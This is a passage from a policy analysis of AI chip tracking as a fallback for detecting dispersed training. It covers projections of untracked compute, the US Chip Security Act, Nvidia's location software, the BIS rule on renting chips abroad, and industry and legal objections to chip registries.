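After three years, untracked chips make up about 9% of total capacity. The amount of untracked capacity falls much less, to 73% of its original level, because 10% of the original chips fail each year (0.9³ = 0.73). The table sets today's capacity at 100 and also shows the result if 40% of new capacity comes from makers outside the scheme.

| Years | World capacity | Untracked, if all new chips are tracked | Untracked, if 40% of new chips are outside |
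|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 (100%) | 100 (100%) |
| 1 | 200 | 90 (45%) | 134 (67%) |
| 2 | 400 | 81 (20%) | 209 (52%) |
| 3 | 800 | 73 (9%) | 364 (45%) |
| 5 | 3,200 | 59 (2%) | 1,315 (41%) |

If 40% of new chips go untracked each year, the untracked share falls towards 40% as the original chips make up less of the total, but the untracked amount grows without limit.

The 40% figure is a stress test, not a forecast. Going by IDC's numbers, suppliers other than Nvidia shipped about 1.3 million accelerators in China in the first half of 2026. At that pace, and assuming each chip was as fast as an H100, which is probably generous, they would supply about 8% of the year's new world capacity if total capacity grew 3.3-fold, or 18% if it doubled. A 40% gap could also come from a tracking scheme's own rules. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a version of the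 US bill that covers only chips exported to foreign countries or transferred within them. If 40% of new chips stayed in the United States, a scheme that tracked only exports would miss them.

The model's growth and retirement rates are also crude. Capacity has recently grown faster than the model assumes. At 3.3-fold a year, the untracked share would be only 2% after three years, although faster growth would not reduce the amount of old hardware still running. The retirement rate is more uncertain, since Epoch AI describes the working life of AI hardware as a matter of controversy. If 30% retired each year instead of 10%, about a third of the original capacity would remain after three years.

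The number of untracked chips matters when the danger depends on a fixed quantity of computing. If 1,100 H100s can, in a year, train a model that a government wants to prevent, it makes no difference whether the world has 15 million other chips or 500 million. Scher and colleagues make this argument against plans that track only new production. In the projection that starts from 15 million H100-equivalents, about 11 million remain untracked after three years, enough for roughly 10,000 such runs.

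An inventory from the five largest operators would account for 71% of the original stock, so most of those chips would not be lost. The other 29% would shrink to about 3.2 million H100-equivalents after three years, still enough for nearly 2,900 runs. A secret developer could never gather all of these chips, but would need less than one in 2,000 of them for one run.

Better training methods make old chips more useful. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If 10% of the untracked chips retire each year while the rest become three times as productive, what the untracked stock can achieve grows 2.7-fold a year, or about 20-fold in three years. Two thirds of the old chips would have to retire every year to cancel out the better methods. Progress can also come in jumps. One study estimates that the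 transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed 7.2-fold by itself.

Danger can be judged by who leads as well as by a fixed amount of computing. A government that mainly cares about who leads could concentrate on the largest owners and worry less about a shrinking untracked share, because the largest developers benefit from better methods too. If the government wants to stop anyone from building a model that could help make a biological weapon, the shrinking share offers little reassurance, because a weaker model can still be dangerous when the leader has a better one.

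### How early to start

A fallback has to begin before regulators lose sight of clusters, because the untracked stock grows while they wait. In the model, a one-year delay doubles the number of chips that start out untracked. At the recent rate of growth, the same delay more than triples that number.

Waiting would also make existing chips harder to find, because sales records become less useful with every resale. Searching for the buildings that house the chips would not help much. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts, so someone could hide a cluster of that size in an ordinary one. Scher and Thiergart also cite an estimate that the work chips do per watt increases by a factor of 1.6 each year. At that rate, the same computing would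 need only about 1.5 megawatts after three years.

With strong political support, a registry of new chips might take less than a year to set up, and the shortest estimate for location checks is six months. The version of the Chip Security Act that Rehman quotes would require exported chips to have a security mechanism within a year of enactment. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, but it was not yet law.

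Usage features will take much longer. By CNAS's estimates for development and widespread use, a programme starting in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress in the year after CNAS made those estimates. They think adding features to existing chips could take just one or two years once the security technology is ready, but only if governments already know where the chips are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that these lead times are about as long as the period in which only a few companies will make advanced chips.

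Training over the internet could cross the EU threshold in 2027 or 2028. Even if that happens several years later, a usage feature begun in response to the first such run would probably arrive too late.

A regulator can therefore have a tool such as a secure meter developed without committing anyone to use it. Most of the delay comes from development and from waiting for new chips to replace old ones. The table lists a suggested sign for when to take each step. The exact numbers are judgement calls, and a regulator should revise them as the evidence changes.

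| Step | Sign that should trigger it |
|---|---|
| Register new data-centre chips, collect inventories from the largest operators, and fund secure meters | None; start now |
| Require reports of resales and of sites above 16 H100-equivalents | A public training run over the internet passes 10²⁴ FLOP, or the five largest operators' share of capacity falls for a year |
| Require location checks on all registered chips | Random checks find more chips missing than breakdowns and clerical errors can explain |
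| Switch on meters or licences | An internet run passes 10²⁵ FLOP, or a model appears that must have needed that much and nobody reported it |
| Seek agreement with makers outside the scheme | They supply a tenth of new world capacity, or begin exporting in large numbers |
| Monitor organisers of large pools of gaming cards | A public run mainly on such cards passes 10²⁴ FLOP |

Some of these signs are already close to appearing. A training run about twice the size of Covenant-72B would trigger the second step. Evidence on ownership is mixed. The five largest operators' share of total capacity was still rising at the end of 2025, but Nvidia reported that its other customers led the growth in its data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026. If those customers continue to lead, ownership could start to become less concentrated, although the five also buy or design chips that do not appear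 in Nvidia's accounts.

Chinese production is growing too. Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 of its 950PR chips in 2026, and its manufacturer, SMIC, plans a fivefold increase in advanced capacity over two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Huawei has also moved the launch of its next chip, the 960DT, from the third quarter of 2027 to the first, according to dpa-AFX's *Huawei Moves Up Ascend 960DT AI Chip Launch To Q1 2027* (2026). Huawei can't yet meet demand at home, so large exports seem unlikely soon. Foreign cloud companies starting to offer Huawei chips at scale would be a better sign of large exports than any product launch.

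Public training runs are an imperfect warning, since a developer with something to hide would not publish one. But they show what the available methods can achieve, so the second step begins at a tenth of the EU threshold. If the largest internet runs keep growing between fivefold and twentyfold a year, they would take about 9 to 17 months to go from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP. That might be long enough to introduce location checks that engineers had already tested, but far too short to design a new chip.

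## What have governments and chipmakers adopted?

Location checks are closer to becoming compulsory than any other tool described so far. Most of the activity is in the United States, where Nvidia and AMD design nearly all high-end AI chips on general sale. Congress is close to passing a bill on the location of exported chips, Nvidia has started to require some foreign customers to use tracking software, and BIS has limited who may rent American chips in overseas data centres.

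### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group that included Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced a matching bill in the House. Two months later, the White House published an AI action plan that, as quoted in Transformer, advised the government to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" to keep AI chips out of countries of concern. This advice gave the bill some political support but was not binding.

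The House Foreign Affairs Committee had passed the Chip Security Act by the end of March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In late June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Senate's version of the defence bill contained the act by 11 November, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

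Eastland reported for Bloomberg on 4 December that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval that congressional leaders needed to include the bill in the final package. People familiar with the talks told her that the bill had changed little and that the package could appear within days. Negotiators had not then released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it. Enactment looks likely, but the details below come from Huizenga's June amendment and could still change.

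The amendment covers AI chips already under US export controls, and computers that contain them, if their makers design or market them for data centres. Gaming cards, ordinary central processors and network switches are exempt. The requirements apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A separate clause exempts any chip inside the United States.

Each covered chip would need a "chip security mechanism", a term that includes much more than technology in the chip. The amendment lists four kinds:

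- regular audits or inventories at the approved site;
- regular statements that every chip is accounted for, from a company with its headquarters in the United States, one of its subsidiaries or another organisation that the Commerce Department considers reliable;
- timed messages from a landmark server;
- any other method that gives "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip to a country of concern.

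Commerce could demand different methods from different regions and companies. An American cloud company could account for chips in its foreign data centres with a statement, as long as it kept continuous control of them and supervised their repair and disposal. A little-known distributor in a country with a smuggling problem might have to accept timed checks. This would put the strictest checks where diversion is most likely, but many exported chips might never undergo a timed check. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US think tank, concluded in September that timed checks would also be the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

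The bill has become looser. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a mark-up from July 2025, contains an earlier version and shows old and new wording side by side.

| Provision | July 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the requirement | One year after enactment, apparently raised from 180 days | One year after enactment |
| What the mechanism has to establish | The chip's location | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a country of concern |
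| Reports of diversion | Licence holders must promptly report credible information | Commerce may require a report when a check fails |
| Record of chips, locations and end users | Commerce may keep one | Commerce may keep one |
| Kill switches | Not required | Not required |

The second row matters for dispersed training because a check that only rules out China or another country of concern need not reveal which city a chip is in. As the third row shows, failure reports had been mandatory, but the June text would let Commerce decide not to require them. If Commerce did require them, it would first have to give owners reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism.

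The July mark-up also lists subjects for Commerce to study, including "workload verification methods", which would check what chips are computing, and ways to change how illegally acquired chips work. Neither appears in the June 2026 amendment. Commerce could still study both under a general heading on unauthorised use, but Congress would no longer be asking for the research that a secure meter or an operating licence needs.

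The clause on kill switches prevents anyone from reading the act as an instruction to require features that might hinder a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. It also covers location features that need physical changes to the hardware. Read literally, the clause does not ban Commerce from imposing such features under some other law. In practice, the department would find it hard to justify a remote off-switch under an act that expressly does not call for one.

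A less noticed clause would let Commerce keep a record of covered chips, with the location and current end user of each. The department could require anyone involved in designing, making, selling or distributing exported chips to supply the information. The clause, which has been in the bill since at least July 2025, would provide the legal basis for an export registry much like the one CNAS proposed. However, the amendment would not require Commerce to keep the record, and the department would need staff to run it. The "end user" listed would probably be the company that operates the servers, not the customers who rent them.

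If the June text became law on 31 December 2026, Commerce would owe Congress a report on suitable mechanisms by late July 2027 and would have to propose regulations by late September. The final rule and the requirement would be due by the end of 2027. Commerce would then review possible improvements by the end of 2028 and could take up to two more years to make them compulsory. Chips already abroad would need a mechanism only when someone re-exported or transferred them. After giving Congress at least 30 days' notice, Commerce could also waive the requirements if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and that other export controls had failed to deal with competing foreign chips.

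### Nvidia's own requirement

Nvidia could act sooner than the Commerce Department because it already has the software. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its service for monitoring chips and estimating their location (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool would confirm the identity and location of customers' chips for the department's audits. Nvidia also said it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips were where they should be.

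Installation had been voluntary, but the new requirement makes it mandatory for a group of buyers that regulators have found hard to follow. The size of the group is unclear because CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says the requirement applies to "some" overseas providers. The requirement does not cover companies, universities and laboratories that run their own servers, American neoclouds, or anyone who buys second-hand.

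Nvidia says the tool already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Even if all were B200s, each a little over twice as fast as an H100, they would make up less than 2% of the 15.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted. The announcement should raise that share, but Nvidia has not said how it will enforce the rule or what will happen to a customer who refuses, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The obvious sanction is to stop selling to that customer, but this would deter a shell company no more than a BIS denial order would.

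Export licences may provide a better incentive. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a regional hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would gladly promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs. BIS could make the software, or an independent equivalent, a condition of the licence, and would then have a reason to check that it stayed switched on.

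Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply with it, according to Infobae. They put nothing in writing, Nvidia has not confirmed his account, and its trade association opposed the bill. The November announcement makes Foster's account more believable, at least for cloud companies willing to install software, but it does not show whether the same checks would work on an owner trying to defeat them.

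### Who may rent chips abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It is the only new measure in force that deals directly with who uses a chip after delivery. It mainly targets companies that cannot legally import American chips but rent them in data centres elsewhere.

Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre will supply a large amount of computing to a company that is based in a restricted country or has its ultimate parent there. The restricted countries are Macau and those under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS decides each application on its merits. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop displays, are exempt.

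"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the speed score used in export controls. An H100 scores 15,824, so the limit works out at

12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

A data centre in Malaysia would stay below the limit if it planned to rent 700 H100s to a Chinese developer, but would exceed it with 1,000. The limit is more than 100 times lower than the one in Executive Order 14110, which applied to clusters of about 100,000 H100s, though the new limit affects only customers from restricted countries. A developer just within the new limit, running its chips at 30% of peak speed, would need about 17 months to reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

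Under the rule, BIS also counts "linked data centers" together, which addresses one weakness of single-site thresholds. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, including over digital links. An operator therefore could not avoid the licence by splitting the developer's 1,000 H100s evenly between two linked buildings.

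If the developer instead rented 700 H100s from each of three unrelated companies, low-communication training could combine all 2,100, enough to pass the EU threshold within a year. It is less clear whether BIS would treat those sites as linked, and each supplier might know only about its own customer. Morrison Foerster highlights the threshold and the method of adding sites together as subjects for companies to raise with BIS before comments close on 19 January 2027.

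Exporters must make enquiries before they can claim ignorance. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that BIS expects them to collect and keep records of a data centre's customer checks, including whether restricted companies own or control its customers directly or indirectly. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, the exporter is presumed to know of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also covers rentals through an intermediary. These records restore some of the information that customer checks under Order 14110 were meant to provide, but for American chips in foreign data centres.

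The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre later starts renting more than the permitted amount to a restricted company, its owner or operator needs a licence even though the chips have not moved. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or face future export restrictions. This improves on shipment records, which cannot show a change of customer. But the regulator still depends on operators to notice and report the change, and a customer that hides its ownership could mislead an honest operator.

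A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies based in the United States, or with an American parent, can receive chips there without a licence if BIS gets regular reports, which Katten describes as monthly. The applications and reports would give BIS a recent record of who received chips in these countries, where it previously knew much less.

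The legal basis for regulating rentals is uncertain. BIS had earlier advised that its export rules did not cover sales of computing capacity, because the seller sent the user no hardware, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had supported a separate bill on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. Nvidia has asked Congress to write the rule's restrictions into law. Congress may soon provide at least some of the powers BIS sought, because another bill in the defence package, the AI Overwatch Act, contains provisions on Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres.

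Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A host government can send inspectors to a building far more easily than BIS can. Import figures would give them a starting count of the chips at each site, and a drop in power use might show that chips had left. Inspectors could not tell from power readings alone whether the remaining chips were training a model.

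### Informants and operating licences

Employees can know things that neither a registry nor a landmark can detect. A technician may know that the machines shown to inspectors are replicas, and a salesperson may know who really controls a customer. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a US bill separate from the three chip bills in the defence package, would pay people who report such information to BIS a share of the resulting fines.

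Rewards could be particularly useful against a dispersed run, because someone has to recruit the sites and coordinate their work. If a plan involves 200 small operators, at least 200 people could report it. But the bill rewards reports of export violations. If all 200 operators were in the United States and had bought their chips legally, there might be no violation to report, and therefore no fine to share.

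Foster wants to go further than verifying chips' location. According to Infobae, he has said he will introduce a bill in 2027 to require licences for operating advanced chips, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. His party will control the House from January, which should help the bill get a hearing. The plan resembles the offline licensing described earlier. It would reverse the Chip Security Act's approach to kill switches, since a chip without a valid licence would lose some or all of its usefulness.

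The details of the licensing scheme will determine how much it could do about dispersed training. A licence checked only when a chip connects to a network might not affect a chip that stays offline. A licence that permits a set amount of computation would limit every chip, wherever it was. A scheme that covered only exports would miss American owners. Licences that could withstand tampering by an owner with physical access to the chip would also need new hardware, which the Chip Security Act does not require.

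### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, is the best-known current test of these measures. It is under criminal investigation in the United States over alleged smuggling of chips to China, according to an NBC News report cited by Infobae. The New York Times reported that a Commerce Department inquiry into the company had passed to the Justice Department. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with export control laws and will cooperate with the American authorities. The investigations continue, and the allegations remain unproven.

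A hypothetical case shows how much investigators could have learned from each tool. Suppose a company in a similar position buys 20,000 H100s for three data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. Nvidia's staff visit two of the sites and count 17,000 chips. The company says the other 3,000 are at the third site, but will not let anyone in.

A registry would list the 20,000 chips, their identities and the three declared addresses, so inspectors would know that they had 3,000 left to find. They could also check that the 17,000 they had found were the registered ones, not replicas or machines borrowed from another owner for the day. But the registry would show the same address for the missing 3,000 whether they were in the closed building, in a warehouse or in China.

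A location check could settle the most urgent part of that question without anyone entering the building. If all 3,000 chips sent correctly signed replies to a landmark in Singapore within 6 milliseconds, none of them could be in mainland China. If any did not reply, investigators would know which chips to ask about, but not where those chips were. Even if investigators proved that the chips were in China, the Chip Security Act would give them no way to turn the chips off.

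If all 20,000 chips were in the right buildings but the company had rented 5,000 of them to a Chinese developer through an intermediary, the registry would be accurate and every location check would succeed. The company would have needed a licence, because the rental would be more than six times the BIS limit. But investigators would have to discover the arrangement from contracts, payments or customer records, and even those might not show whether the developer was training a model or serving one to the public. To find out, they would need logs from the cloud company or evidence from the chips themselves.

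### Who, where and what use

The measures adopted or close to adoption mainly help the US government keep exported chips out of certain countries. A developer who spread 1,100 H100s across a hundred American offices could reach the EU threshold in a little over a year. No American measure now in force would require those offices to declare their chips, prove where the chips are or report the training run. If the chips were abroad, regulators would have a better chance of finding them and, for large rentals, of identifying the customer. But they would still have no reliable way to tell that small sites were training the same model, so these measures can't yet replace the ability to see training in a large cluster.

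| Measure | Position in December 2026 | Who has the chips? | Where are they? | What are they used for? | Exported chips | Chips in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House action plan | Policy advice since July 2025 | No | Suggests exploring checks | No | Yes | No |
| Chip Security Act, June 2026 text | Cleared for the defence bill; not law | Optional record | Yes, by timed check, audit or company statement | No | Data-centre chips | No |
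| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement and site checks | Announced 30 November | Existing customers | Yes | No | Some cloud companies | Software voluntary |
| BIS rule | In force since 19 November | Licence and customer records | Intended destination | Only whether a restricted company rents a large amount | Yes | No |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Separate bill | If an informant knows | If an informant knows | If an informant knows | Yes | Only if linked to an export violation |
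| Foster's operating licences | Bill planned for 2027 | Possibly, through licence applications | Not by itself | Could limit use without identifying it | Likely | Unclear |
| Malaysian disclosure plan | Announced by a minister | Data-centre operators | Declared site | Power use only | Imports into Malaysia | No |

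## Why do chipmakers and owners object?

The Chip Security Act became looser as it moved through Congress, while chipmakers lobbied against it. Former congressional staff told the news site Semafor that Nvidia got several bills weakened by counting on most aides' lack of technical training, according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). Some of the industry's objections are still good, and they are harder to answer when a scheme goes beyond locating exported chips to monitoring what chips compute or listing their domestic owners.

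### Is the technology ready?

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposed mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" mechanisms. In a letter to Congress the previous July, the association, whose members include Nvidia, and other trade groups had asked for location checks to be "validated at a global deployment scale" before any law required them, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*. Their worry is reasonable, because a demonstration on a few cooperative chips is weak evidence about millions of chips behind firewalls, some owned by people trying to cheat. Hoefer, in *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, adds that tracking would impose major costs on trusted American firms and do little to stop the next DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose models surprised the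 industry in 2025.

Nvidia's own conduct is the best evidence against the claim that tracking chips is infeasible. In 2025 the company told congressional staff that locating chips would take entirely new technology and that smugglers could easily fool it, Freedom Bunker reports. By December it had confirmed that it had built location software, and it launched the feature the following May. Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's reaction in private talks was "yeah, of course we can do this", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). One former staffer accuses the company of lying to Congress. A kinder reading is that Nvidia doubted whether any check could withstand a determined owner, and nobody has yet shown that one can. Google has less reason to doubt its own staff, and it already tracks the chips in its data centres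 for security, according to two people who spoke to Reuters.

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) describes an independent assessment by Jacob Feldgoise's team at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The team asked whether each way of locating chips was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and timed replies to a landmark server met all four criteria. Mail-in inspections, video inspections and inventory software fell short on security. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspection never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed checks. Feldgoise still warns of "serious limitations", and expects location checks to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs rather than stop smuggling.

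The association was wrong to suggest that timed checks might be infeasible, at least for an online chip whose owner cooperates. "Untested" is still a fair description of checks on chips whose owners don't cooperate, and of secure meters and operating licences, which exist only as designs and partial prototypes. But no new system could meet a demand for proof at global scale before any deployment. Publishing the error rates of Nvidia's own tool would do more to settle the dispute than further letters.

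### Does a remote feature create a security hole?

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, posted in August 2025, argues that a control able to reach all of its chips would be a single point of failure, because anyone who captured it could use it against every chip, including those in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and supercomputers. Nvidia compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. Recent history supports this worry. In 2024, US officials said that hackers linked to China had broken into American telephone companies and copied information that police had requested under court orders.

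The main precedent Nvidia cites is the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Each chip had its own secret key, and two federal agencies each held half of it. With every call, the chip sent a block of data that would let officials with both halves decode the conversation. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the chip checked this block with a code only 16 bits long. About one random block in 65,536 would pass, so a computer could usually find a false block that passed in less than an hour. A caller who sent the false block could still use the chip's strong encryption, but the government could not decode the call. Privacy advocates and security experts criticized the scheme, few people bought the device, and the government abandoned it.

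Nvidia treats the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in government access, as a warning that backdoors endanger users. But the flaw Matt Blaze found in Clipper let users block the government's access while still using the chip's encryption. That flaw is the more awkward lesson for chip tracking, because a chip's owner is the person most likely to attack the tracking mechanism.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that a timed location check is nothing like Clipper because it needs no new hardware and cannot read the customer's data, and a company would run it openly. Nvidia describes its own software in similar terms, as read-only and unable to stop a GPU, according to HWSW's *Nehezíti az Nvidia a chipcsempészek dolgát*. The Fund overstates its case when it claims that the Chip Security Act bans kill switches, since the act just doesn't require them. A database of chip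 locations would be worth stealing, but thieves could do much less harm with it than with an off-switch.

The objection does hold for operating licences, which resemble the parking brake in Nvidia's analogy. CNAS points out that companies already build controls that restrict users. iPhones refuse unauthorised apps, and some video games rely on a security chip to stop cheating. But a faulty licence server could halt data centres around the world, which is far more serious than someone losing the use of an app or a game.

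In 2025 Nvidia accepted only optional software that the customer controlled. Since November 2026 it has required some overseas cloud companies to run its location tool. That makes it hard for Nvidia to argue that compulsory tracking is dangerous in itself, though it can still object to a remote off-switch.

### Would monitoring expose customers' work?

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group, accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to locate chips. But in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, it objects to the phrase "workload verification methods" in an earlier draft of the act. ITI's Mike Flynn argues that even alluding to reports on customers' computing would alarm foreign governments and companies. They would have reason to worry, because a rival who saw a log of a developer's training runs could learn when the next model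 was due and how much the developer had spent on it, and a foreign ministry would not want Washington to know what it was computing.

Location checks need not expose customers' work, because a landmark records only how quickly a chip replied. Security specialists quoted in TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* agree that engineers can build such checks without compromising customers' confidentiality. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that a rough location is a small addition to what operators already record, since they log each GPU's power use, which can reveal training schedules. The extra data is small, but customers who dislike a supplier's monitoring can change supplier, and they could not avoid a legal duty that way. American investigators can also often get business records from a company more easily than they could search the customer's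 own files.

The Fund offers reassurance that the act verifies where chips are, not what they compute. That limit is a shortcoming when training is dispersed, and ITI's objection applies to any evidence about what the chips compute. Meters that certified only that a model had stayed below a computing limit would expose far less, but ITI has the stronger argument until someone builds meters that work across many owners.

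### Will buyers turn to foreign chips?

Flynn predicts that Chinese companies would advertise their chips as "tracking-free". Todd Tiahrt, a former congressman, cites a precedent in Townhall. In 1998 he voted for a defence bill that put commercial communications satellites under ITAR, the US arms-export rules that cover missiles, after reports that American firms might have helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and selling them as "ITAR-free". The Defense and State Departments eventually concluded that the restrictions were harming American industry and security. Because Congress had written them into law, reform took nearly 15 years.

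Buyers' suspicions also have some basis. In 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put trackers in some server shipments they thought might go to China. Nvidia denied installing any trackers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia*, but customers who have read the Reuters story may not care about the difference between a hidden tracker and an open location check.

The satellite comparison is weaker than it looks because satellite buyers could turn to capable European manufacturers, whereas Huawei cannot yet meet demand in China. Tiahrt cites Huawei's growing shipments, but Huawei made those sales in China, where export controls already keep out the best American chips. The sales are therefore poor evidence of how a buyer in Brazil would react to tracking.

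The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that if the government cannot tell where chips go, it will block sales to whole regions, which would drive customers away faster than a location check. Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes allowing larger exports, up to about 1,700 chips, for hardware with certified security features. Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology also say the bill would make American chipmakers more competitive, according to Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*, though these companies would presumably profit from it. On balance, location checks would probably lose chipmakers few sales while American chips remain well ahead. Workload reports or licences that Washington could refuse to renew would give buyers a much stronger reason to leave, and Tiahrt is right that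 a rule fixed in statute is slow to undo.

### Should the state register private computers?

The objections so far come mainly from companies that sell abroad. Chip tracking as a fallback for dispersed training would also have to cover domestic owners who have no export licence to lose. They object that a computer is a general tool for research and expression, and that the state has no business keeping a list of who owns a powerful one. Nearly everyone on the list would have done nothing wrong. A government that built the list to find dangerous training runs could later use it to find dissidents, tax targets or hardware to seize.

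Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 puts a version of this view into law. The state may restrict the private ownership or use of computing resources for lawful purposes only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest in public health or safety. A federal registry would override the act, but the act shows that the objection already has political support, though no one has yet proposed registering domestic chips in a serious bill.

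Governments already register other private property, with mixed results. Car registration works well because owners need it to drive on public roads. A police officer can read a number plate from the pavement, and an owner needs the papers to sell the car. American states run these registries under their general power to regulate roads and safety. But in 1989 an obsessed fan killed the actress Rebecca Schaeffer after a private investigator obtained her address for him from California's vehicle records. Congress restricted access to such records in 1994, and the Supreme Court upheld the restriction because states had been selling the data, which made it an article of commerce that Congress could regulate.

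Radio licences rest on federal power over interstate commerce, since signals cross state lines. Station owners had a reason to want licensing, because unlicensed stations drowned out licensed ones. Inspectors could find a transmitter by following its signal. When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, the government ordered amateur stations to shut down, and it already had a published list of them. Licensing later failed for citizens' band radio, when radios became cheap. Millions of Americans took it up in the 1970s, many without a licence, and the regulator dropped individual licences in 1983.

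Firearms are the closest match for AI chips, since owners keep them indoors and nobody can detect them from the street. Congress began registering machine guns and some other weapons in 1934, using its power to tax. Owners comply partly because the penalties are severe and they cannot legally sell an unregistered weapon. Registering guns that people already own has gone badly. New York required owners of newly banned semi-automatic rifles to register them after 2013. They registered about 44,000, while an industry estimate put the number in the state at nearly a million. Leaks are also a danger. In 2022, California's justice department accidentally exposed the personal details of about 192,000 people who had applied for permits to carry concealed guns.

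Chip owners are likely to register their chips if they get something in return, as car owners do, but otherwise to avoid it, as many of New York's rifle owners did. A chipmaker could help by tying warranties, repairs and security updates to an up-to-date record. That would persuade a university or hospital that needs support, but someone who bought used H100s for cash and can maintain them would have little reason to register.

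### Could American law reach chips that never leave?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the government power over exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, with criminal penalties for wilful violations. It could support tracking exported chips, but offers little basis for a rule on a sale between two Texas companies. This limit already creates a loophole that ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* calls the "Northern Virginia problem". If a rule doesn't apply inside the United States, Chinese customers may rent computing in the suburbs of Washington instead of Malaysia.

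Computer-misuse law is even less helpful. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits access to a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that liability depends on whether someone was entitled to enter the system, not whether they misused it afterwards. A person who bought a chip is entitled to use it, so training a forbidden model on it would not break this law. The act might even hinder tracking, since a chipmaker that switched on a location feature in a customer's machine without permission could face a claim of unauthorised access.

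Subsidies offer a limited way to track chips. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion for the American semiconductor industry, including $39 billion in incentives to build factories and related plants. The Commerce Department could, in principle, require factories that receive future grants to report every AI chip they produce, which would supply the first entry in a registry. But the requirement would not bind the chips' later owners or cover chips made in Taiwan.

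Executive Order 14110 based its domestic reporting rules on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law about defence supplies that Congress has to keep renewing. Under those rules, the government asked a few large companies for information. Stretching the same law to cover a permanent list of thousands of small owners would invite a lawsuit. The Federal Aviation Administration faced one after it began making hobbyists register their drones in 2015. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in 2017 because Congress had barred the agency from regulating model aircraft. Congress restored registration later that year in the annual defence bill.

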